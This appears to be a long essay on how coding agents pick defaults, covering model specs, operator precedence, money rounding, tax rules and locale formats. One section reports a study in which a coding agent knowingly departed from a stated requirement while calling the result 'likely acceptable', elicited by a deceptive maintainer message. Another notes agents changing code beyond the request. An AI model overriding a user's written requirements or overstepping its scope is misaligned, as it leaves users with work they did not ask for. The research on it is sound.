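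In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new specs and considers them similar in philosophy. Under the new spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out a consequence the user may have missed, but it should not predict what the user will eventually decide and then act as if the user had already decided it.

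The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows how this could work. A user asks for flights, a hotel and transport for a business trip to London, and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant first replies with a short plan that assumes non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, neither of which the user mentioned, and asks for corrections. This lets the user check several defaults at once, before the assistant spends any money.

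That version also required a shared understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI noted that if the assistant asks too often, people get used to approving everything without reading it.

The Model Spec distinguishes two strengths of default, and the same distinction is useful for conventions. Hints in the context can override the weaker kind, called a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level principle. Most formatting conventions should be of the weaker kind, so an agent should change them if the shop's other pages are formatted differently. Removing protections for other people should require more than a hint. Mowshowitz reports that in the new version, OpenAI has moved the control of side effects from the top level, which users can't override, to the user level, although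 this may change little in practice.

These documents describe what the companies intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In earlier tests by OpenAI, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. These scores cover the whole document, including safety rules, and the models tested are older than those now on sale, so they are weak evidence of how well current agents choose defaults.

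### The user's words come first

A convention doesn't apply when the user has already specified what they want, such as when a manager asks for a calculator that works strictly from left to right instead of following the usual order of operations. But agents sometimes find reasons to ignore a written requirement.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call one form of this specification satisficing. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough. In Wang and Zhang's definition, three things have to happen:

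- The agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement.
- It then commits to another choice that doesn't.
- It accepts the second choice for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

Their main example comes from DeepSWE, the benchmark that Yao and colleagues audited for unstated requirements. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to extend a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. When some fields fail to convert, the user can supply new data to fix them, and the task instructions explicitly required that this preserve the fields that had already converted.

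The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. But then a failed field that received no new data would lose its original error message. The agent wanted to keep that message, although the task didn't ask for it, so it merged all the old data with all the new, which let new data overwrite fields that hadn't failed. In its reasoning, the agent called the result "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

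To bring such choices to light, Wang and Zhang interrupt the agent just before it writes code. A message that claims to come from the people who maintain the task asks where the agent concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. A follow-up message admits that this was untrue, apologises, and has the agent check each reported choice against the task description. The agents' reports on the 113 DeepSWE tasks contained four types of reason:

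| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | Reports, GPT-5.6-Luna | Reports, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinterpretation | The words can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement matters more | 13 | 23 |

These counts don't measure how many requirements the agent broke, because the message prompts it to name such places and some reports concern choices it was still unsure about. Two other AI agents labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the labels they disagreed on.

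The pass rates are more informative. Over four runs each, the method raised GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate from 44.3% to 50.2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 53.3% to 57.1%. For GPT-5.6-Luna, most of the gain came on the 61 tasks where the agent had reported satisficing. Just asking the agent to review its plan for mistakes raised the pass rate only from 43.4% to 44.2%, although that comparison rests on a single run. Wang and Zhang argue that the agent has already accepted its reason, so it doesn't see a mistake to report.

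The method doesn't always help. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more such choices, it passed 44.4% with the method and 54.2% without it. Wang and Zhang don't measure how often the agent's reason is a convention, but "people usually do it the other way" would easily count as reinterpretation or a lowered standard, and it would sound more respectable than most excuses. An agent that cites a convention should therefore first check that the request doesn't address the point.

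Users sometimes make slips in their instructions. The manager might leave out a "not", or type 100% tax instead of 10%. OpenAI's 2025 text tells models to lean towards asking before any potentially costly action when the user may have made a mistake. Asking is better than silently correcting the instruction, because the manager knows which figure is right and the agent only suspects it.

### Extra features

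A convention governs how the agent builds what the user asked for and does not justify adding features. A clear message for division by zero is part of building a calculator, because the calculator would be defective without it. A button that emails quotes is a separate feature, no matter how many other shops have one.

A project's habits can change what a task includes. If every feature in the repository comes with tests, the job includes writing tests for the calculator, but not rewriting the checkout page's tests.

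Somebody has to read and maintain extra edits even when they work, and those edits can change behaviour that other people rely on. Askell and colleagues sensibly say that when Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The user then learns about the problem and keeps control over the size of the change.

It is hard to tell how often agents overstep. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) write that AI editing tools routinely change code beyond the request, but their evidence is a 2025 study by Mozannar and colleagues that predates current agents. Their own research shows that benchmarks are bad at detecting these changes. Starting from a survey of more than 150 code benchmarks, they found only two that test edits to existing code using instructions written by people.

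Of the two benchmarks, CanItEdit has tests that run nearly all the code in each file, so they have a fair chance of catching damage outside the requested edit. EDIT-Bench takes its tasks from developers' daily work but has a median of four tests per problem. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined the problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines and found that in 59% of them, the tests would not detect changes outside the part the user wanted edited. Even thorough tests can miss an unwanted addition that doesn't break anything, such as an extra email button.

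Some recent models may err in the other direction. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, recommends telling a coding agent who owns the code if it reports nearby problems without fixing them. The guide doesn't include data on how often this happens, but ownership seems like the right consideration. A developer working alone may welcome a small fix to nearby code, but a colleague may not want their file changed without warning.

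### Whose conventions?

One objection to tests based on common practice is that "what most people want" favours majorities, and in software especially the habits of rich, English-speaking countries. For example, many web forms require a first name and a last name, but plenty of people in Indonesia have only one name, so they have to invent another or enter the same one twice. An agent that writes such a form is following a real convention, but not one that these users share.

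Benchmarks for coding models can have the same bias. EDIT-Bench drew on requests from nearly 500 developers, and 85 of its 108 original instructions were in English. Another 15 were in Russian, four in Spanish, three in Chinese and one in Polish, with none in Hindi, Arabic or Indonesian. A model could do very well on such a benchmark even if its defaults suit only part of the world.

One reply is that the agreement test concerns the people who will use the software. If the shop is in Jakarta, Indonesian naming habits are the relevant ones, even if others are more common in the training data. This answers much of the objection in principle, but the agent may not know where the shop is, and it can't infer much about the customers from a request in English. OpenAI's new default on "relevant" social norms has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which society is relevant.

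Ayres and Gertner's work suggests another reply. They showed that the majority's preference isn't always the efficient default, even ignoring fairness. If the majority can easily opt out of the minority's preferred rule, but the minority can't easily opt out of the majority's, the minority's rule may work better for the group as a whole.

Suppose 98 of every 100 customers have a first and a last name and two have only one name. A single box marked "full name" causes the 98 almost no inconvenience, while two compulsory boxes may lose the shop the other two customers' orders. The single box therefore does less harm, even though most customers have two names. A shop that has to pass first and last names separately to a delivery company may still need two boxes, in which case the agent can make the second one optional.

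This won't work for every convention, because some have no version that suits everybody. The calculator has to read "1,500" as either 1500 or 1.5, and even if people can change the setting, the default will inconvenience some of them. The best the agent can do is base the default on the people who will use the software and make the setting visible enough that others know they can change it.

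## How should an agent handle operator precedence and rounding?

An agent writing a quote calculator has to decide which operations to do first and how to round fractions of a cent. Nearly everyone agrees on the order of operations in ordinary arithmetic, so the agent can follow it without comment. Rounding is harder because tax authorities set their own rules, which differ from one another and from the defaults of common programming languages.

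Suppose a customer wants one item at 12.40 and three at 4.15, and an employee types 12.40 + 3 × 4.15. Multiplying first gives 12.40 + 12.45, or 24.85, which is the correct total before tax. Working from left to right gives 15.40 × 4.15, or 63.91.

### How a program puts multiplication first

A program that accepts typed expressions needs a parser, the part that works out which numbers each operator applies to. A common design has one rule for each level of precedence:

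- An expression is one or more terms joined by + or −.
- A term is one or more factors joined by × or ÷.
- A factor is a number, or a whole expression in brackets.

To parse 12.40 + 3 × 4.15, the parser starts with the rule for expressions, so it looks for a term. It reads 12.40 and ends the term at the plus sign, because a term can't contain a plus sign outside brackets. It then reads 3 × 4.15 as the second term. The program adds the two terms only after both are complete. Brackets override this order because a factor can contain another expression, which the program must evaluate before using the result.

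A programmer would make the calculator work from left to right by putting all four operators into one rule. This version is about as hard to build as one that follows the usual operator precedence, so the choice should depend on what the staff expect.

Running the typed text as Python or JavaScript code would give the calculator the usual precedence without extra code, but it would also let anyone using the calculator run other commands, including ones that read or delete data. The calculator would also use the language's notation. In both languages, ^ compares two numbers bit by bit instead of raising one to a power, so a member of staff who types 5^2 would get 7, with no error message.

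### When left to right is the right order

In Windows Calculator, pressing the keys for 12.40 + 3 × 4.15 gives 63.91 in standard mode, which works from left to right, and 24.85 in scientific mode, which multiplies first.

Standard mode imitates a pocket calculator that can display only one number. When the user presses × after 12.40 + 3, the display changes to 15.40, so the user can see what the next number will multiply. People who add up a bill this way expect each key to act on the displayed number, so a calculator that delayed the addition would confuse them.

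The manager's staff will see the whole expression they type, so they will read it as they would on paper. If the manager had asked for a keypad with a one-number display, evaluating left to right would be a reasonable default, but the agent should mention it because some staff will be used to calculators that follow operator precedence.

### Where the convention runs out

For the four basic operations, software follows the order taught in school. Microsoft's *Calculation operators and precedence in Excel* gives the example 5+2*3, which Excel works out as 11, and (5+2)*3, which comes to 21. But agreement breaks down soon after that:

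| Calculation | Excel | Python | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minus two squared, without brackets | 4 | −4 | Error |
| 2 to the power 3 to the power 2 | 64 | 512 | 512 |
| −7 divided by 2, as a whole number | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| The remainder of that division | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Excel applies the minus sign before the power, so `-2^2` gives 4. Python, like most mathematics textbooks, applies the power first, so `-2**2` gives −4. JavaScript won't run `-2**2` without brackets.

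Excel evaluates operators of equal precedence from left to right, so `2^3^2` is 8², or 64. Python and JavaScript evaluate chained powers from right to left, so `2**3**2` is 2⁹, or 512.

Languages differ in how they round a negative quotient to a whole number. Python rounds down, while JavaScript programs usually drop the fraction. The table uses Excel's QUOTIENT and MOD functions, which are inconsistent with each other. For −7 divided by 2, QUOTIENT gives −3 and MOD gives 1, but 2 × (−3) + 1 is −5, not −7.

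This can affect a shop that stores money as whole cents. A refund of 27.34 is −2,734 cents. If a Python program splits this into whole dollars and leftover cents, it gets −28 and 66, and simply joining the two will show the customer −28.66. The same code in JavaScript produces −27 and −34. The safe method is to set the minus sign aside, split the positive number, then put the sign back. An agent that moves code from one language to the other needs to check this, because both use `%` for the remainder.

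The expression 6÷2(1+2) has no agreed answer. Treating 2(1+2) as ordinary multiplication and working from left to right gives 9, while doing the implied multiplication before the division gives 1. Calculators on sale differ in which answer they give. In Python the expression fails because Python treats 2(1+2) as an attempt to call 2 as a function.

For a shop, the most important of these cases is probably the percent key. In Excel, 10% means 0.1, so 100+10% is 100.1. On many pocket calculators the same keys give 110, because the percentage applies to the number before it. Staff who want to add a 10% surcharge to a quote will expect 110, and they may not notice the error if the expression is long.

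The manager never mentioned powers or percentages, so the agent doesn't have to support them. It can accept the four basic operations and brackets, and show a clear message for anything else. If the work calls for powers, it is better to require brackets in ambiguous cases than to pick one of two conventions. Asking staff to add a multiplication sign delays them by a few seconds, which is better than risking a wrong quote because they got 9 when they meant 1.

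### When the user changes the rules

An agent must also be able to drop the usual operator precedence when the manager asks for strict left-to-right evaluation. Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble setting aside familiar meanings.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict the final value of every variable in short programs, given a complete set of formal rules for running them. In one version, the rules had their usual meanings. In another, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In a third, the operators kept their usual meanings but were written as letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few models will have encountered in code.

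These are the percentages of correct predictions for four of the models on 162 programs that people had written:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |

Most models did much better with a symbol they had never seen than with a plus sign that meant minus, so the main difficulty was that the new rule contradicted what they had learned. They could read the rules well enough, since most matched nearly every rule to its description in a separate multiple-choice test, even with the meanings swapped.

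Asking a model to reason step by step didn't fix this. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings, but with swapped meanings the score fell from 5% to 2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a model can learn to follow such rules, at least in short programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its score dropped from 69% to 39% when familiar symbols changed meaning and to 47% with unfamiliar symbols. The conflict with familiar meanings therefore explains only part of the drop on long programs.

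The study has several limitations here. Its programming language puts brackets around every operation, so it tests the meaning of operators but not their precedence. The models also had to predict results by reading the code, while a coding agent can run it. And the study first appeared in October 2025, with models much weaker than those available in December 2026.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, February 2026) is a smaller study of newer models. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 trick questions about digital logic. One question redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of "AB or (not A)B". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition, but the other two used the ordinary meaning and answered B.

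Claude and ChatGPT each correctly answered six of the seven questions that redefined something (85.7%), and Gemini answered five (71.4%). Thota and colleagues write that this was the hardest type of question for all three models, but in their figures ChatGPT did slightly worse on another type. With so few questions, the study mainly shows that the problem still existed in early 2026.

If the manager wants left-to-right evaluation, the agent can easily guard against using the usual order by writing a test before the parser. The test should check that 12.40 + 3 × 4.15 gives 63.91, so that it fails if the parser uses the usual order. It has to mix operators, since 12.40 + 3 + 4.15 gives the same answer in either order.

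### What to do with half a cent

Ten per cent of 24.85 is 2.485, which is exactly halfway between 2.48 and 2.49. The customer's total depends on what the program does with the half cent and on when it does it:

| Method | Tax | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round the tax, with halves going up | 2.49 | 27.34 |
| Round the tax, with halves going to the even digit | 2.48 | 27.33 |
| Add the unrounded tax and round only the total | 2.485 | 27.34 |
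| Round the tax on each single item, then add | 2.50 | 27.35 |

Rounding only the total gives 27.34 under either rule for halves, because 27.335 is halfway between 27.33 and 27.34, and 27.34 ends in the even digit. But if the page also shows the tax and rounds it separately to the even digit, the customer sees 24.85 plus 2.48 with a total of 27.34, when the two amounts add up to 27.33. In the last row, the tax on one 4.15 item is 0.415, which rounds to 0.42. Three of those make 1.26, and adding the 1.24 tax on the first item brings the total tax to 2.50.

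A rounding mode is the rule for shortening a number. *Rounding in Python*, a programmer's blog post, lists the five modes in IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all computers follow for numbers with a fractional part. Three of them round in a fixed direction (up, down, or towards zero). The other two round to the nearest number and differ only for exact halves. "Half to even" picks the neighbour whose last digit is even, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. "Half away from zero" turns 2.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −3.

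The "half up" rounding that most people learn at school can mean two different rules. Some programs round halves away from zero, so −2.5 becomes −3, while others round them towards the larger number, so −2.5 becomes −2. If a shop rounds 2.485 in tax to 2.49 on a sale, and its software later rounds the refund of −2.485 to −2.48, the customer gets back a cent less than they paid and the accounts don't balance.

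### Why half to even exists

Always rounding halves up adds a small bias. Suppose tax is 10% and the last digit of a pre-tax total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. That digit becomes tenths of a cent in the tax. Rounding takes 0.1 to 0.4 cents from totals ending in 1 to 4 and adds the same amounts to totals ending in 6 to 9, so these cancel out. But it always adds half a cent to totals ending in 5, for an average gain of 0.05 cents per quote, or 50 dollars over 100,000 quotes.

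Rounding half to even sends about half of ties down instead of up, so the errors tend to cancel. Amos's *How to Round Numbers in Python* gives this as the reason Python's built-in `round()` works that way, and it is a good reason when a program averages many rounded measurements.

Rounding half to even helps a shop less than it would if prices ended in random digits. A 10% tax on 24.95 is 2.495, and the even neighbour is 2.50, so half-to-even and half-up both round up. The same is true of every total that ends in 95. A shop that often charges such prices would collect the extra half cents under either rule.

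### Which tools do what

The common tools don't agree on halves:

| Tool | 2.5 becomes | −2.5 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python, `round` | 2 | −2 |
| JavaScript, `Math.round` | 3 | −2 |
| Excel, ROUND | 3 | −3 |
| SQL Server, ROUND | 3 | −3 |
| PostgreSQL, `round` on exact decimals | 3 | −3 |

The PostgreSQL database usually rounds 2.5 to 2 if the column holds binary floating-point numbers instead of exact decimals. In Excel, the macro language VBA rounds halves to even, but the worksheet rounding function does not. So a shop that calculates tax with JavaScript in the browser, checks it with Python on the server and reports it from a database can get amounts that differ by a cent, although every line of code looks reasonable.

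Python's choice has surprised many programmers. In *python 3 round bug*, a 2018 discussion on the language's bug tracker, Storchaka (2018) told the person who opened it that the function works as documented. Months later, a user listed seven other languages, including Java, Go and Rust, that round 2.5 to 3. Yoo (2016) had answered a similar complaint from a teacher in *About the Round Function*, pointing out that IEEE 754 prescribes the same rule.

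Older versions of Python rounded halves away from zero, and programs that relied on this got no warning when it changed. One participant in *python 3 round bug* called this "a possible source of late-discovered (or undiscovered) bugs". An agent that updates an old Python program should therefore look for rounding in any code that handles money. An agent writing new code can avoid the issue by specifying the rounding mode and rounding in one place, so that the result doesn't depend on which language does the rounding.

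### Why 2.675 becomes 2.67

Naming the rounding mode isn't enough if the stored number is slightly off. In Python, `round(2.675, 2)` returns 2.67, as a contributor explains in the Python forum thread *Trying to understand rounding*. Both half to even and half up would round an exact 2.675 to 2.68.

This happens because Python and JavaScript store ordinary fractional numbers in binary, as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. They can store 0.5 or 0.375 exactly, but no finite sum of such pieces equals 2.675. The computer stores the closest number available, about 2.6749999999999998, which is below the halfway point, so the function correctly rounds it down.

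The quote calculator has the same problem. Python code can take 10% of 24.85 in two obvious ways. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a number just above 2.485, which rounds to 2.49. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 100 gives a number just below 2.485, which rounds to 2.48. Python's rule for rounding halves doesn't apply, because neither result is exactly halfway. The customer's total therefore depends on which expression the code uses, and nobody chose that expression with rounding in mind.

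Tests may not catch a rounding mistake. A test that calculates the expected tax with the same line of code it is checking will pass even if that line is wrong. A test on a total of 50.00 will also pass, since its tax has no fraction of a cent. A useful test uses a total ending in 5 and an expected result worked out by hand.

The usual remedy is a decimal type, which stores numbers in base ten, as people write them. Python's standard library and SQL databases both provide one. In Python, the agent should create a decimal from the text "2.675", which keeps the exact value, because creating it from the binary number 2.675 copies that number's error. The agent should also account for the library's default rounding mode, which rounds halves to even unless the programmer chooses another.

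Another option, common in JavaScript, is to store whole cents. Either way, 10% of 2,485 cents is 248.5 cents, and someone has to decide how to round the half. Exact arithmetic keeps that half from becoming slightly more or less than a half, so the shop's rounding rule applies.

Exact arithmetic also can't divide 10.00 evenly among three people. Three shares of 3.33 make 9.99, so the program needs a rule for who pays the last cent.

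### Currencies without two decimals

Currencies differ in how many decimal places they use, but code that stores amounts in cents often treats them all as having two. The Japanese yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, and a sample receipt from Japan's National Tax Agency shows all amounts in whole yen. The Kuwaiti dinar is divided into a thousand fils, so it needs three decimal places.

If a program multiplies every price by 100 before sending it to a payment service that expects whole yen, the customer pays a hundred times too much. The currency standard ISO 4217 gives the number of decimals for each currency, and many programming libraries include this list. Once the agent knows the currency, it can look up the number without asking the manager.

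### What tax authorities require

No single rounding rule is right everywhere, even for the same 10% tax. The rules below apply to invoices, not quotes, so a shop may not break any law by quoting a cent too little, but customers will notice if the invoice shows a different amount.

Australia's 10% goods and services tax closely matches the manager's request. According to the Australian Taxation Office's guidance *Tax invoices* (2025), a business with one taxable sale on an invoice rounds the tax to the nearest cent, with half a cent rounded up. For a sale of 24.85, the tax is 2.49 and the total is 27.34. An Australian shop that used exact decimals with Python's default half-to-even rounding would charge 2.48 in tax, a cent too little.

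For invoices with several sales, the ATO lets a business add up the sales and then round the tax. The business can instead work out the tax on each sale, shorten it if the accounting system can't store all the decimals, and round the sum. If an invoice lists ten different items at 1.04 each before tax, the tax on the 10.40 total is 1.04. A system that works out tax per item and stores only two decimals records 0.10 for each, which adds up to 1.00. The ATO accepts both results, and the customer can use a different method from the seller.

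In Britain, the rule for rounding value added tax (VAT) depends on the type of business. The *VAT guide (VAT Notice 700)* from HMRC, the tax authority, lets a business that invoices other businesses drop any fraction of a penny from the total VAT on an invoice. At a 20% rate, the VAT on goods worth £4.99 is 99.8 pence, so such a business may charge 99 pence. A retailer that works out VAT for each line or invoice must not always round down, but it may round each amount to the nearest penny, which here gives £1.00.

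*Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers*, from HMRC's internal manual, explains why the rules differ for invoices and retail sales. When one business invoices another, rounding usually lowers both the VAT the seller owes and the VAT the buyer can claim back, so the state loses nothing. Shoppers can't claim VAT back, and the price they pay already includes it, so a retailer that rounded the VAT down would keep the fraction.

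The manual has an exception that might well cover the quote calculator: rounding down may be acceptable if a retailer genuinely sets its prices before VAT and then adds the tax. The calculator adds VAT to a pre-tax price, but the agent can't tell from that how the shop sets its prices. HMRC tells traders to round up fractions of half a penny or more, but it will consider another method if the result is fair and reasonable.

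British businesses can also round line by line. HMRC then accepts rounding down to a tenth of a penny, which turns 86.76 pence into 86.7, or rounding to the nearest penny or half penny. A business must use its chosen method consistently, so an agent that adds a new calculator to an existing shop could make the business inconsistent if the calculator uses a different method, even a sensible one.

Since October 2023, a seller in Japan that issues the official type of invoice may round the tax only once for each tax rate on the invoice, according to the National Tax Agency. The seller can choose to round up, round down or round halves up. If an invoice lists three items at 105 yen each, all taxed at 10%, the tax on the total is 31.5 yen, so the seller can charge 31 or 32 yen in tax. Rounding the tax on each line from 10.5 to 11 would give 33, which the rules don't allow.

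Even a specialist company's default can break such a rule. The payment company Stripe used to round the tax on every line of an invoice. Stripe's *Qualified Invoice System in Japan* tells customers that this did not fit the new Japanese system. The default was reasonable when Stripe chose it, before Japan changed its law.

None of these authorities gives rounding half to even as the normal rule for tax, although Britain's rules allow it. So an agent that rounds tax amounts with Python's built-in `round()` is following a convention from programming and statistics when tax law has its own.

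Tax guidance can also reveal a much larger mistake, which is adding tax to a price that already includes it. If the included tax is 10%, it makes up one eleventh of the price. The agent should still make the calculator add 10%, as the manager asked. But if the shop's site already displays prices with tax included, staff will probably type those prices into the calculator. The agent should point this out, because the error on this quote would be about 2.50 rather than one cent.

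### How often agents get this wrong

There seems to be no published measurement of how often coding agents mishandle money or choose the wrong rounding rule. The nearest work, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (June 2026), tests whether models can spot numerical errors in existing code, such as overflow or an unsafe test for equality. Spotting an error when asked is easier than avoiding it while building something else, and a wrong tax rule isn't a numerical error.

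Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, had models build 46 small web applications, including calculators, from detailed requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 combined with a tool called GPT-Engineer did best, fully meeting 53.8% of the requirements. Because the requirements were written out, this result doesn't show how well models follow unstated conventions. Liu and colleagues also don't report arithmetic separately, so we can't tell whether the calculators gave correct answers. The models they tested are well behind those now on sale.

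Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could ask current agents for a quote calculator in the manager's words, then enter a few dozen totals that end in 5, some refunds and some prices in yen. They could run each agent several times, since the choice between multiplying by 0.1 and dividing by 100 may vary between runs. Recording whether agents mention their rounding rule would be as useful as recording which rule they pick.

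### What the agent should do in each case

A coding agent building a calculator should have it evaluate multiplication and division before addition and subtraction in a typed expression, without commenting on it. The people who use the calculator agree on this order, and a comment would only make the manager wonder what was wrong. If the agent is explicitly told to use a different order, it should do so and test the result.

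The agent should leave out support for powers, percentages and missing multiplication signs, or have the calculator ask for a clearer expression. If the job needs one of these features, the agent should choose the interpretation that matches the tools the staff already use and mention that choice in a sentence.

An agent should also use exact decimals for money without being told. No shop wants its totals to depend on how a programmer wrote "ten per cent", and few managers could say whether they prefer binary fractions. The agent should also use the standard number of decimal places for a known currency without asking. If the existing code stores prices as binary fractions, the agent should convert them carefully where they enter or leave its own code and tell the manager that the rest of the code still uses them, because changing how the whole shop stores money is a separate job.

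To choose a tax rounding rule, the agent should first look at how the shop's checkout rounds, since both the manager and the customer want the quote to match the final bill. If the agent can't tell from the checkout but knows the country, it can look up the tax authority's rule. In either case it should report the rule it chose with an example the manager can check, such as "tax is rounded once per quote, with half a cent going up, so 24.85 becomes 27.34".

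If the agent can't find out the country or the type of business, it should ask before the calculator produces any amount that a customer will pay. A shop manager probably won't have a useful answer to a question about "rounding modes", so the agent should ask which country the shop pays tax in and whether its customers are mostly businesses or members of the public. Those answers are usually enough to choose the rounding rule.

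## Which language, region and time settings should it assume?

Suppose the shop is in Germany, where people write twelve euros forty as "12,40", and a member of staff types this into the quote calculator. JavaScript programs often use `parseFloat` to turn typed text into a number, and it accepts only a point as the decimal mark. According to Mozilla's reference page *parseFloat()*, the function stops at the first character it can't use and ignores the rest, so "12,40" becomes 12 without an error message. If the calculator reads every number this way, the earlier quote of 12,40 + 3 × 4,15 becomes 12 + 3 × 4, and the total with tax is 26.40 instead of 27.34.

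The stricter function `Number()` returns "not a number" for the same text, so the calculator could at least show an error. But German staff expect the comma to work, and few German managers would think to ask for it. The agent therefore has to know which country's conventions the calculator should follow.

### Where a locale comes from

A locale identifies a set of language and regional preferences, such as how to write numbers and dates and how to sort a list. W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, explains that a locale is usually written as a language tag. The tag `de` means German, and `de-CH` means German as used in Switzerland.

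Software looks up what each tag implies in a shared data collection, the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR). Native speakers and linguists check the entries, and according to the Unicode CLDR Project, all modern operating systems and browsers use them. So the agent needs to pass the right tag to a function already on the machine, rather than remember details such as how the Swiss write large numbers.

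| Setting | The number 1234.50 | The date 3 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,234.50 | 4/3/2026 |
| Britain | 1,234.50 | 03/04/2026 |
| Germany | 1.234,50 | 3.4.2026 |
| German-speaking Switzerland | 1’234.50 | 3.4.2026 |
| Data that programs exchange | 1234.50 | 2026-04-03 |

Choosing the tag is harder because the clues can conflict. The operating system has a region setting, the browser sends websites a list of the user's preferred languages, and a web page can declare its own language. A shop assistant in Berlin may use a browser in English only because the laptop came that way.

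W3C recommends formatting data according to the language of the surrounding text. This is sensible for the calculator, because someone who reads "1.234" in the middle of a German page will assume it uses German formatting. The browser's language list is more useful for deciding which version of a site to show.

A locale also doesn't determine the currency. A German visitor to an American shop still owes dollars, so the software can change the price's formatting but must not replace the dollar sign with a euro sign.

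### Numbers and dates with two readings

"1.234" means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in Germany and a little over one in Britain. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, points out that confusing the two formats changes a quantity by a factor of a thousand. The calculator should read it as the larger number on a German page. It can then display the amount as "1.234,00 €", so that the cents make it clear which reading it used.

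Euro prices rarely have three decimals, so a point followed by three digits in a price probably separates thousands. That clue doesn't help with a weight in kilograms, which can have three decimals. "1.5" isn't a valid German number at all, because German uses the point to separate thousands and three digits must follow it. A common shortcut deletes every point and then changes the comma to a point, which turns "1.5" into 15. It would be better to show a message and let the employee retype the number.

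JavaScript's built-in locale tools format numbers for display but don't convert typed numbers back, so a calculator can print German totals correctly and still misread German input. For example, `parseFloat` turns "1.234,50" into 1.234. A test should therefore enter both "12,40" and "1.234,50" through the form.

Dates have the same problem. Americans read 03/04/2026 as 4 March and the British read it as 3 April, as HelpMeTest's *Date, Time, and Timezone Testing* notes. A program that assumes the wrong order silently turns 132 dates a year into different valid dates. These are the first 12 days of every month, except dates such as 4 April, where the day and month are the same number. Dates after the 12th cause an error instead, since there is no month 25, for example. Software that displays dates to readers from several countries can avoid the problem by writing the month as a word.

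### One format for programs, another for people

The usual rule is to store and exchange data in one fixed format, and to use the local format only where people read or type. W3C calls the fixed format "locale-neutral". For numbers, this means a decimal point and no thousands separator. For dates, it means ISO 8601, which puts the year first, as in 2026-04-03. If a user writes decimals with a comma, a calculator should convert "12,40" to 12.40 on entry, work with that value throughout, and convert the total back for display.

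If the shop instead saved each quote as the staff typed it, "1.234" in the database could mean either 1234 or a little more than 1. The agent can follow this rule without mentioning it, because nobody using the calculator will see the stored form.

The rule is less clear when people and programs use the same file. In a CSV file, a German copy of Excel normally expects decimal commas and semicolons between fields, and it may turn "3.10" into the third of October. The agent should use German formats if the manager wants to open the file, and follow the accounting program's documentation if that program will import it. An Excel workbook often suits both, because it stores numbers in a neutral form and displays them in the reader's own format.

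Fixed formats are the better default for logs because, although people read them, they also search them with other programs and send them to colleagues abroad.

### Letters, sorting and names

The agent should use a fixed case conversion for codes, file names and commands, not one that depends on the computer's locale. Some programming languages, including Java, use that locale when they change capitals to small letters. This can cause errors in Turkish, which has both a dotted i, whose capital is İ, and a dotless ı, whose capital is I. On a Turkish computer, a program that uses the locale turns the discount code "WINTER" into "wınter", which doesn't match the "winter" in the database.

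Turkish names should be lowercased by Turkish rules. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must find duplicate accounts in a Turkish customer database. Python's standard functions lowercase the name IŞIK to "işik" instead of "ışık", so an agent that relies on them will fail to match two accounts that belong to the same person.

Sorting also depends on the language. JavaScript's default sort compares the numeric codes of characters, which puts "Äpfel" (apples) after "Zitronen" (lemons) in a German product list. Czech sorts "ch" as one letter, and Serbian does the same with "dž", "lj" and "nj". A language can also have more than one order. German dictionaries sort ü as u, which puts Müller after Muhr, while German phone books sort it as ue, which puts Müller first. Either is fine for a short product list, so the agent can use the standard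 order for the locale.

Splitting names into parts causes problems, and not only for people with a single name. Many Spanish speakers have two surnames, and in Hungary and China the family name comes first. Code that treats the last word as the surname will file Gabriel García Márquez under M instead of G. Unicode's specification for locale data devotes a whole part to formatting people's names, which suggests that an agent shouldn't invent its own rules. If the calculator only prints a name on a quote, it can store the name exactly as the customer writes it.

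### Past events and future appointments

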